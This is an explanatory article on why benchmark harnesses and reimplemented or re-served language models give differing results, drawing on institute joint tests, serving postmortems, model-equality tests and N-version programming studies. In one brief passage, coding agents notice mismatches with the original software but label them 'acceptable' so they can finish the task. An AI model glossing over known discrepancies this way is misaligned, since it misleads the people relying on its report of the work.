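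Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, most of the errors disappeared, but the success rate moved only within the range of chance because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agents could now solve tasks in ways that the smaller allowance had ruled out. In one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory before they had written any code of their own. Other AI models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

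Scores under the strictest and loosest settings differed by 6 points, more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard. Killing containers over a brief memory spike was a fault, at least in a test of programming ability. Once that is fixed, how much memory to give an agent depends on what the test is meant to measure. Anthropic suggests setting the guaranteed memory and the memory limit separately, with the limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but too low to raise the score noticeably. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

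The effect will be smaller where tasks need less memory. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run such comparisons deliberately. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports a trial in late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, but their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points.

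The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on reply length. Singapore's original score of 89.9% would have looked believable on its own, but after the corrections it rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the gap was larger and did not come from a mistake. The British team measured a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The Singaporean team had also included four worked examples. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores that different prompting strategies produce, instead of treating one score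 as correct.

For a later exercise on agents, the institutes agreed on a common setup beforehand. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two open models on two sets of hacking tasks. The baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same two tools. The teams then changed one setting at a time. Neither different prompts nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature clearly hurt one model, Model E, but not the other. (The report's list of key findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

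A common setup removes accidental differences, but it also gives every team the same faults. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this made four of ten attempts fail. Teams that compared only their scores wouldn't have noticed, since they all had the same instructions. Analysts found the error when they searched the transcripts for signs of trouble in the environment, which appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Not all of these attempts failed because of the environment, since the search matched phrases such as "Timeout" and some tasks could be solved another way.

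Another part of the exercise had two language models and human annotators judge the same records of agents handling fraud and private data, in nine languages. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, one judge model disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the humans. The annotators could see the models' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree more often, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

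### Separating faults from legitimate differences

When two harnesses disagree, testers can find the cause by making one stage identical at a time. Starting with the last stage, scoring, takes the least work. Testers save the replies from one harness and score them with both, much as the GSM8K experiment applied three extraction rules to one set of replies. Unless a judge model does the scoring, a disagreement on even one reply means that the extraction or scoring code differs.

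This step would have exposed the differences in answer extraction in the GSM8K trial, but not the effect of the length limits. If a limit cuts off a reply before the answer, both scorers will mark the answer as missing. The step also requires a record that both scorers can use. The three MMLU implementations used different outputs from the model (the probabilities of four letters, a written answer and the probabilities of four complete answers), so a file of written replies wouldn't have been enough.

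The testers check the prompt next. Each harness writes out the exact text it would send for the same question, and the testers compare the two texts character by character, without having to run the model. On MMLU, this comparison would have revealed the missing subject line at once. The testers then send one set of prompts through both harnesses with the same temperature and length limit. If the replies differ more between the harnesses than between repeated runs of one harness, the cause must be in how the harnesses call the model. This step would have revealed the TriviaQA discrepancy.

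At every stage, the testers need to compare results on individual questions as well as totals, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose two harnesses score the same 1,000 saved replies, and both report 70%. The first is correct. The second rejects numbers with a comma, such as "1,200", which marks 40 right answers wrong. It also accepts a number from anywhere in the working, which marks 40 wrong answers right. Testers who read the 80 replies on which the harnesses disagree would find both faults within a few minutes. The errors would also stop cancelling out as soon as someone tested a model that wrote its numbers without commas.

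Comparing results question by question takes more care when the model has to run again. In the institutes' exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark on some attempts and failed them on others, under the same settings. If a model solves a task half the time, two runs will give different results half the time, even when nothing is wrong with either harness. Testers therefore have to repeat each task and compare success rates. In that exercise, uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, but finding a fault in one task may take more attempts.

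Once the testers know why the scores differ, they can check whether either harness breaks a rule set by its documentation or the benchmark. A harness that does is faulty. Otherwise, the difference is a choice that whoever publishes the score should report. If no rule covers that choice, the benchmark's maintainers can add one. Terminal-Bench, for example, had no rule on how to enforce its memory recommendations.

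Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how much users must redo after a change. A change to the tasks, prompts or resources raises the first number, and users have to run their agents again. A change to the scoring raises the second, and users only need to rescore their saved results. A change to the documentation raises the third, and the old scores remain valid.

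## Checking a reimplemented or re-served model against the original

Two harnesses can also disagree because they run the model with different code. The developer of an open model usually publishes a program to run it, but others write their own. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs many models through one interface, and vLLM can serve many users at once. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, lets researchers read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. Companies that sell access to open models use vLLM, a similar program called SGLang, or private code.

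A fault in a reimplemented or re-served model can invalidate a safety result even if the harness is sound. If a researcher finds the component behind refusals in a faulty copy, the finding may not hold for the model that people use. If a company's servers cut long replies short, a test of dangerous capabilities run on them will score the model too low.

### How copies go wrong

To track word order, many models rotate pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with a word's position. Some programs pair adjacent numbers in a list, while others pair each number in the first half with its counterpart in the second. If a reimplemented model uses the wrong pairing, it writes nonsense and someone notices at once. A wrong setting for long texts is harder to notice, because it may have no effect until a text is thousands of words long.

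Normalization rescales the numbers in each layer to keep them in a manageable range. The formula includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A copy that uses 0.00001 where the original has 0.000001 will usually give almost the same output, so this mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

Other faults affect the text before it reaches the model. The tokenizer may omit or misplace the special token that marks the start of the text. The chat template, which adds the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, may be out of date. The model will often still answer fluently, but its answers, including its refusals, may change.

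Quantization is a deliberate change that stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model less exact. A company that serves a quantized model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but its customers are using a different model from the one the developer tested.

### Why two correct copies can write different text

Requiring both copies to give identical replies to the same prompt often rejects a correct copy, because rounding can change the reply even at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token.

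Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and is adding 1,000, 4 and 4. A program that starts with 1,000 + 4 gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. A program that starts with 4 + 4 gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Neither program has a bug, because the mathematical definition of a sum doesn't specify which order to use.

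Two copies of a model can give different replies to the same prompt because they add numbers in a different order. Many models calculate in bfloat16, a format with about two or three decimal digits of precision. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and many logits are about this large. Suppose that, before the final rounding, one copy calculates 20.07 for "big" and 20.05 for "large". These round to 20.125 and 20, so it outputs "big". The other copy adds in a different order and gets 20.06 and 20.07, which round to 20 and 20.125, so it outputs "large". The two copies are then continuing different texts, and the rest of their replies can be very different.

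Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described the general difficulty in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (1989). They were studying systems that run several independently written programs and take a vote. When programs make decisions by comparing rounded numbers, nobody can guarantee that correct programs will make the same decision. For example, two programs testing whether a temperature is above 100 degrees might calculate it as 99.99 and 100.01. Treating numbers within 0.1 of each other as equal doesn't help, because the programs can then disagree about whether a difference is above or below 0.1. A language model also compares rounded numbers for every token it writes.

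A model can give different replies to the same request even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes this to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, so the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each part of the graphics processor can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some parts idle, so the software splits each sum between them, which changes the order of addition. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the parts of the processor finish their work, but the calculations that produce a reply give exactly the same result every time if the whole batch is the same.

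Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

These differences can affect scores as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because an early change in a long chain of thought can lead to a different answer.

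Programmers can remove the dependence on batch size by fixing the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The fixed-order version was slower, taking 42 seconds in one of its tests, compared with 26 for the ordinary version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the method. The method makes one program repeatable on one type of hardware, but two different programs may still add in different orders.

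### Comparing copies on the same text

When two copies of a model each generate text, one different token can change everything after it. Testers can avoid most of this trouble by giving both copies the same finished text and recording the probabilities that each assigns to the next token at every position. A text of 1,000 tokens then gives 1,000 comparisons.

The usual measure of the difference at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token x the probability p(x) and the copy gives it q(x), then

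KL = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum covers every possible token. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A copy with 69%, 21% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.0003, and one with 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.085, nearly 300 times as much. Testers can also compare the logits directly, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. TransformerLens can shift logits in this way when it loads a model, so a direct comparison could raise a false alarm.

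Testers should look at individual positions as well as the average. If a fault causes a divergence of 1 at ten positions out of 1,000, the average is only about 0.01. The strength of the original's preference also helps to distinguish a fault from rounding. If one token's logit is 0.125 higher than another's, the model prefers that token by 53% to 47%, and rounding could easily reverse the order. If the original prefers a token by 95% to 5% and the copy prefers the other one, rounding is a much less likely explanation.

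To find where a difference begins, testers record each layer's output in both the original and the copy. In a model with 80 layers, they can start by comparing the outputs of layer 40. If these already differ by more than rounding would explain, they try layer 20, and otherwise layer 60. About seven comparisons are enough to find the layer, and testers can then search its parts in the same way. Small rounding differences build up from layer to layer and can hide where the problem starts. To prevent this buildup, testers can give each layer of the copy the input that the same layer received in the original. Some copies also rearrange the calculation, for instance by merging the normalization weights into the next step. Some of their internal values then differ for a legitimate reason, so testers compare only the points where the two calculations should produce the same values.

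Programmers in other fields use the same approach. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI released in July 2026, describes eight projects in which people used AI agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. The teams reported their own results, most of which nobody has independently reproduced. One team rewrote STAR, a program of over 20,000 lines that matches fragments of RNA to their places in a genome. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. The remaining faults interacted, so correcting one often lowered overall agreement, and the agents then undid the correction. The team then let the agents add code to both programs that traced single fragments step by step. This showed where the programs diverged, and agreement rose above 99.8%. One fault was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR had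 "greater than", which mattered only when two values were equal.

After finding a difference between the copies, testers can repeat the comparison at higher precision. Between 16 and 32, neighboring numbers are about 0.000002 apart in the 32-bit format, compared with 0.125 in bfloat16. If rounding caused the difference, the difference should become thousands of times smaller. If it stays about the same, at least one copy probably has a fault, or the two have different settings.

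A gap that disappears at 32-bit precision is weaker evidence about its cause, because programs often use different code for different number formats, and switching to 32 bits may bypass a fault in the 16-bit code. Rounding can also cause large gaps in models that send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which subnetworks receive the token. These gaps usually disappear at higher precision too.

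### How much difference to allow

Correct copies of a model differ slightly, so testers have to choose a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept. If they set it too low, they will waste time investigating rounding differences, and if they set it too high or measure the wrong thing, they will miss real faults.

A faulty copy's predictions can still correlate closely with the original's. In another project from the field report, a team had agents rewrite an extension to bayesm, a statistics package that economists use to estimate people's preferences. On data from 946 bank customers, the new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. But for 11 of the 14 quantities in the model, the two versions' averages differed by more than the team's tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations. The original adjusted a setting separately for each quantity, while the agents'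 version used one fixed number. Correlation couldn't reveal the problem because shifts and changes of scale don't affect it, so it would be 1 even if a copy doubled every prediction.

The choice of test data also matters. In a second extension, the agents wrote code that divided by a variance instead of multiplying by it. The first tests passed because every quantity in them had about the same variance and another part of the program compensated for the error. The fault became obvious in a model where one quantity was about nine times as uncertain as the others. Similarly, a faulty language model could pass a test on a short English prompt if the fault affects only long texts or other languages.

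Close agreement on some outputs does not show that the others agree. The STAR team compared five properties of each match, such as its position. When the team ran the new program inside a full analysis pipeline, it found that a field it had not compared was off by 33, which doubled the average reported quality of the data.

Testers can set a sensible tolerance by running the original with several batch sizes and on more than one type of processor, and measuring how much its outputs vary. If the KL divergence between these runs never exceeds 0.0005, a copy that diverges from the original by 0.0006 is unremarkable, but a divergence of 0.01 needs an explanation. The testers can then deliberately add a small mistake to the copy, such as a wrong normalization constant, and check whether the divergence exceeds the tolerance.

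People checking a reimplemented or re-served model should choose the tolerance before they see the results. A programmer on one project found that agents usually noticed when their output differed from the original, but tended to call the difference "acceptable" so they could finish the task. People under pressure to release software are tempted to do the same.

### Why the libraries' own tests miss faults

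Transformers and vLLM have large test suites, but many faults get past them. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024, 230 in Transformers and 83 in vLLM. Crashes were the most common symptom, but 37% of the Transformers bugs and 43% of the vLLM bugs produced wrong results without a crash. In one case, vLLM could give incorrect output if the maximum text length wasn't a multiple of its storage block size.

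Tests caught only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs (6%) when programmers introduced them. This figure probably understates how many bugs the tests catch. If a test fails while a programmer is still working on a change, the programmer can correct the mistake before it enters the library, so it never appears among the bug fixes.

Jiang and colleagues then ran the tests on 139 of the Transformers bugs to see why the tests had missed them. In 45 cases, no test ran the function that contained the bug. In another 58, a test ran the function but not the part with the bug. For example, the tests for the Idefics2 model always turned off a cache that stores earlier calculations, so they couldn't detect a bug that occurred only when the cache was on.

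In the other 36 cases, the tests ran all the faulty code and still passed because they didn't check the results closely enough. One bug affected mBART, a translation model that multiplies the numbers representing each word by a scaling factor. When a user changed the size of the vocabulary, the library replaced the component that does this with an ordinary one that didn't scale the numbers. The test checked the shape of the new table of numbers, which was correct. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the change would have been a better test.

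vLLM relies more on comparison with another implementation. About 21% of its tests use differential testing, often with Transformers as the reference. Jiang and colleagues warn that vLLM could inherit errors from Transformers in this way, although they don't report a case where it did. If someone then corrected the error only in vLLM, these tests would fail.

### Serving faults that evaluations missed

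Developers can have the same trouble with their own models. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the software that served the models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so it has to keep several implementations consistent with each other.

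The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second fault, a wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply in English could include Thai or Chinese characters.

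The third fault was in how the software makes a short list of the most probable tokens before choosing one. On Google's chips, two steps of this process worked at different precisions and could identify different tokens as the most probable. When they did, the most probable token sometimes dropped out altogether. This was the consistent comparison problem inside a single program. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug in the fast, approximate method that made the short list. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

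The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The code that reproduced it gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so a tester who repeated the comparison there would have seen no discrepancy and might have blamed rounding for the original one. The size of the error was a better clue, since rounding doesn't remove a token that is much more probable than the others. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

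Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the new software on a small group of servers. The evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide rare faults. Suppose a fault ruins 1% of replies on a test of 1,000 questions where the model normally scores 80%. The expected score falls to 79.2%, but chance alone commonly moves such a score by more than a point. Comparing probabilities on fixed text could detect the same fault if the comparison ran on the affected servers under realistic conditions. Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters and planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

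More faults reached users in 2026, this time in the code around the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change to Claude Code, its programming tool. The tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn too, which made Claude seem forgetful. An evaluation would trigger this bug only if it included a break of more than an hour, and there is rarely a reason to include one.

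### Testing a model behind an API

People who send requests to a model through a company's API usually can't see its layers and often can't see its probabilities, so they may have only its replies to compare.

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, through different companies and kept everything else the same. Every model's score varied by company, and the gaps were larger for the new model GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3. Some companies returned empty or shortened replies, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. With gpt-oss, one service never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so its scores were the same at all three levels. Some of the gaps came from overloaded servers refusing requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. An unreliable service could therefore score lower even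 if it ran the model correctly.

Benchmark scores can miss differences between a reimplemented or re-served model and the original, because two different models can get the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more direct test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects several replies to each prompt from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The test checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do.

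Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 60% of positions on average, as do two replies from the API, but a reply from one source matches a reply from the other at only 45%. The test statistic is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.30. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester mixes all the replies, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 3 of the random divisions give 0.30 or more, the two sources are probably different. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to companies serving Llama models in 2024, 11 of 31 services differed from the weights Meta had released.

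*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a later method that needs fewer replies from the company. For each prompt, the tester gives the API's reply a numerical score and ranks it among many replies from a trusted copy of the model. If both sources run the same model, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank. If the API's replies tend to rank near the top or bottom over many prompts, that reveals a difference. The requests can look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a company to recognize the test and serve a better model during it.

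These tests can show that two services differ, but not why they differ or whether the difference matters. With enough replies, they could detect harmless rounding differences. Reproducing the company's random choices and checking its reply token by token is more precise. Epoch AI notes that this kind of method needs a correct local copy, knowledge of the company's software and access to settings such as the random seed, which many companies don't offer.

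Developers can also test the behaviour that their customers care about. Moonshot AI, which makes the open model Kimi K2, publishes a program that sends the same requests to its own service and to other companies that host the model. The program compares how often the model uses a tool, such as a search engine, and whether its instructions to the tool have the right format. An agent can't do much if these instructions are malformed, even if it writes fluently. The comparison treats Moonshot's own service as correct.

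### When the original is wrong

A copy that agrees perfectly with a faulty original has the same fault. The field report gives the example of BamSurgeon, a standard genetics program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that scientists can test whether other software finds them. After changing a fragment of DNA, BamSurgeon works out the fragment's place in the genome again, which leaves a recognizable pattern that real mutations don't have.

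A team at MinosAI used agents to write HelixForge, a replacement for BamSurgeon. Geneticists checked the output for signs that the data was artificial. One such pattern appeared in about 1,971 fragments per run with BamSurgeon and in fewer than one with HelixForge. If the team had only required the same output as BamSurgeon, HelixForge would have had to reproduce that pattern. The team also had an independent standard for accuracy, because it had chosen how common each mutation should be. BamSurgeon's average error was 0.076 and HelixForge's was 0.034. These results come from one person's DNA and one region of a chromosome, and HelixForge's code isn't public.

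The check can also be at fault. One of the team's early tests sampled the data in a way that made HelixForge appear to have a problem. The agents responded by changing HelixForge, which had been correct.

An apparent mistake in a language model's original code may be part of the model, because training adjusts the weights to suit the code it runs on. If that code used an odd normalization constant, a copy that corrects the constant will be less faithful and will probably work slightly worse. But if the mistake is only in code the developer released after training, a copy should leave it out.

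Testers who can't see the training code can measure how well each version predicts ordinary text. Training rewards good prediction, so the version that predicts better is probably closer to the code that trained the model. This test needs no trusted reference, but it may not show which version is closer when the differences are small. It could also miss a fault in the chat template, since ordinary text doesn't use one.

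## Why independently written programs fail together

Comparing two implementations can't expose an error that both make, so agreement between two harnesses is stronger evidence that both are correct if their programmers tend to make different mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers working on flight controls and reactor shutdown systems needed to know how much programmers' mistakes differ, and their experiments remain some of the best evidence.

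In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. Butler and Finelli (1991) explain the attraction with a short calculation in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail at once. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶. There are three pairs, so the vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. If the versions always fail together, the vote fails on one input in a million, the same rate as a single program.

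Some advocates applied the same reasoning to testing. They proposed writing two versions, running both on a huge number of inputs and accepting every output the two agreed on, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the right answers. Both ideas depend on the versions failing independently. Earlier studies had either assumed this independence or come across shared errors without being able to test the assumption properly, as Knight and Leveson (1986) point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

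### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether independently written programs fail independently. Final-year and graduate students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given size, and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, including the intermediate results.

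Another research group had already used this problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove the ambiguities that group had found in the specification. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They answered questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Each student also received fifteen worked cases for debugging and a function that compared decimal numbers at limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences wouldn't count as failures.

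Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. The oracle was a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already gone through several million tests in the earlier project. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold version's. A fault shared by all 28 programs would have gone undetected, but detecting it would only have raised the count of joint failures.

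Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Yet 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

### How many joint failures chance would produce

Independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. Program 3 failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and program 20 on 936. If their failures were independent, they should have failed together on about two inputs (1,000,000 × 0.002297 × 0.000936), but they failed together on 325. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20 also failed on all of them, although the two programs were written at different universities.

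To get an expected figure for the whole set, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance that no program fails on an input, P₀, and the chance that exactly one does, P₁. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence gives

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in their table, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. (Their published test statistic implies 126, probably because of rounding.) The number of joint failures would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √126, or 11.2, so

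z = (1,255 − 126) / 11.2 ≈ 100.5

Knight and Leveson report that the observed number is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The gap is even larger for bigger groups. If failures were independent, three or more programs would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

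A tester who compares two programs needs to know how often the second fails when the first does. For a randomly chosen pair, Knight and Leveson's tables imply about 1.8%. That is 36 times the 0.05% expected if the programs failed independently, but a comparison would still have exposed at least 98% of the failures. The rate varied widely between pairs. Program 22 produced half of all the failures and usually failed alone, so comparing it with almost any other program would have exposed it. Program 20 failed whenever program 8 did, so comparing those two would have exposed program 8's failures only where they gave different wrong values.

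Knight, Leveson and two colleagues later used the same programs to study self checks, and in 2026 another team repeated the experiment with coding agents.

### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They explain two of the shared ones.

One fault came from four programmers comparing the cosines of angles rather than the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. The cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of 1° is 0.99985, so a program that keeps three digits treats the two angles as equal. The fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs.

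The other concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point lies between the other two and 0° if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another only 37 times. The counts differed because the rest of the code differed, but the first program failed every time the second did.

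Knight and Leveson blame these shared faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and they don't think the specification contributed. The unshared faults they describe are slips, such as one programmer typing y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. A second programmer is unlikely to repeat such a slip but may well share a misconception. For example, two programmers writing a harness could easily both assume that the last number in a reply is the model's answer.

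### Hard inputs are enough

Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson say in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it, which is higher for harder inputs.

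Now choose two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall chance of a joint failure, take the average over all the inputs that might occur:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so (E[θ])² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least this often, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

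Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.3, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. The average program fails on 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00399 of inputs, or about 0.4%. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.00399² of inputs, or about 16 per million. Under this model they both fail on 0.01 × 0.3² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.000901 of inputs, or 901 per million, which is about 57 times as many. If one program fails, the chance that the other fails too is 0.000901 / 0.00399, or about 23%, because the first failure makes it likely that the input is hard.

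A low failure rate doesn't mean that programs fail independently. If the failure probability θ were 0.3 on every input, two programs would fail together on 9% of inputs, as independence predicts, even though both were unreliable. Reliable programs may depart further from independence because their remaining failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs.

The variance also limits the benefit of adding more versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If each program has a 60% chance of failing on an input (θ = 0.6), a majority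 of three has a 65% chance.

These results are averages over possible pairs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. The model is also hard to use for predicting how often real programs will fail together, because the variance is difficult to estimate, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes.

The structure of a task can make some inputs more likely to expose mistakes than others, even if programmers find them equally easy. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this error masking. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions is true, and two versions each miscalculate the same condition on 1% of inputs, independently of each other. The mistake can affect the answer only when all the other conditions are false. If they are all false on 10% of inputs, each version visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs,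 and both fail on 0.001%. If the visible failures were independent, both versions would fail on only 0.0001% of inputs, a tenth of the true figure.

The anti-missile program contains many such "or" steps, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case for masking. A harness has the same structure if it counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, since a scoring error on one attempt changes the task's result only if the other nine failed.

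### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider programmers who use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. If θ_A and θ_B describe the two methods, then

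P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose, in the earlier example, that method A has trouble with 1% of inputs and method B with a different 1%. Each program still fails on about 0.4% of inputs, but the two fail together on only 7 inputs per million, compared with 16 under independence and 901 when both programmers use the same method.

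Bishop describes a case of negative dependence in real programs. PODS was a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often pairs of faults caused joint failures. Some pairs never did, because one program failed only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so at least one of them was always right.

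There is only modest evidence that writing programs in different languages makes them less likely to fail together. Bishop found little connection between the language and the number of shared faults in design or specification. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a much larger study, found that pairing programs in different languages helped somewhat, but not very much when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal.

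Littlewood and Miller's result suggests combining scoring methods that have difficulty with different inputs. Two scorers that look for the same phrase in a model's reply will probably misjudge the same oddly worded replies, even if they are written in different programming languages. A person who reads a sample of the replies will also make mistakes, but probably on different ones.

### Which joint failures escape a comparison

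When two programs fail on the same input, comparing their outputs misses the failure only if the wrong outputs are identical. Knight and Leveson also counted failures where the wrong outputs differed, because they were studying systems that vote, and a vote can fail if two of the three versions are wrong, even in different ways. Their figures therefore overstate how much a comparison would miss.

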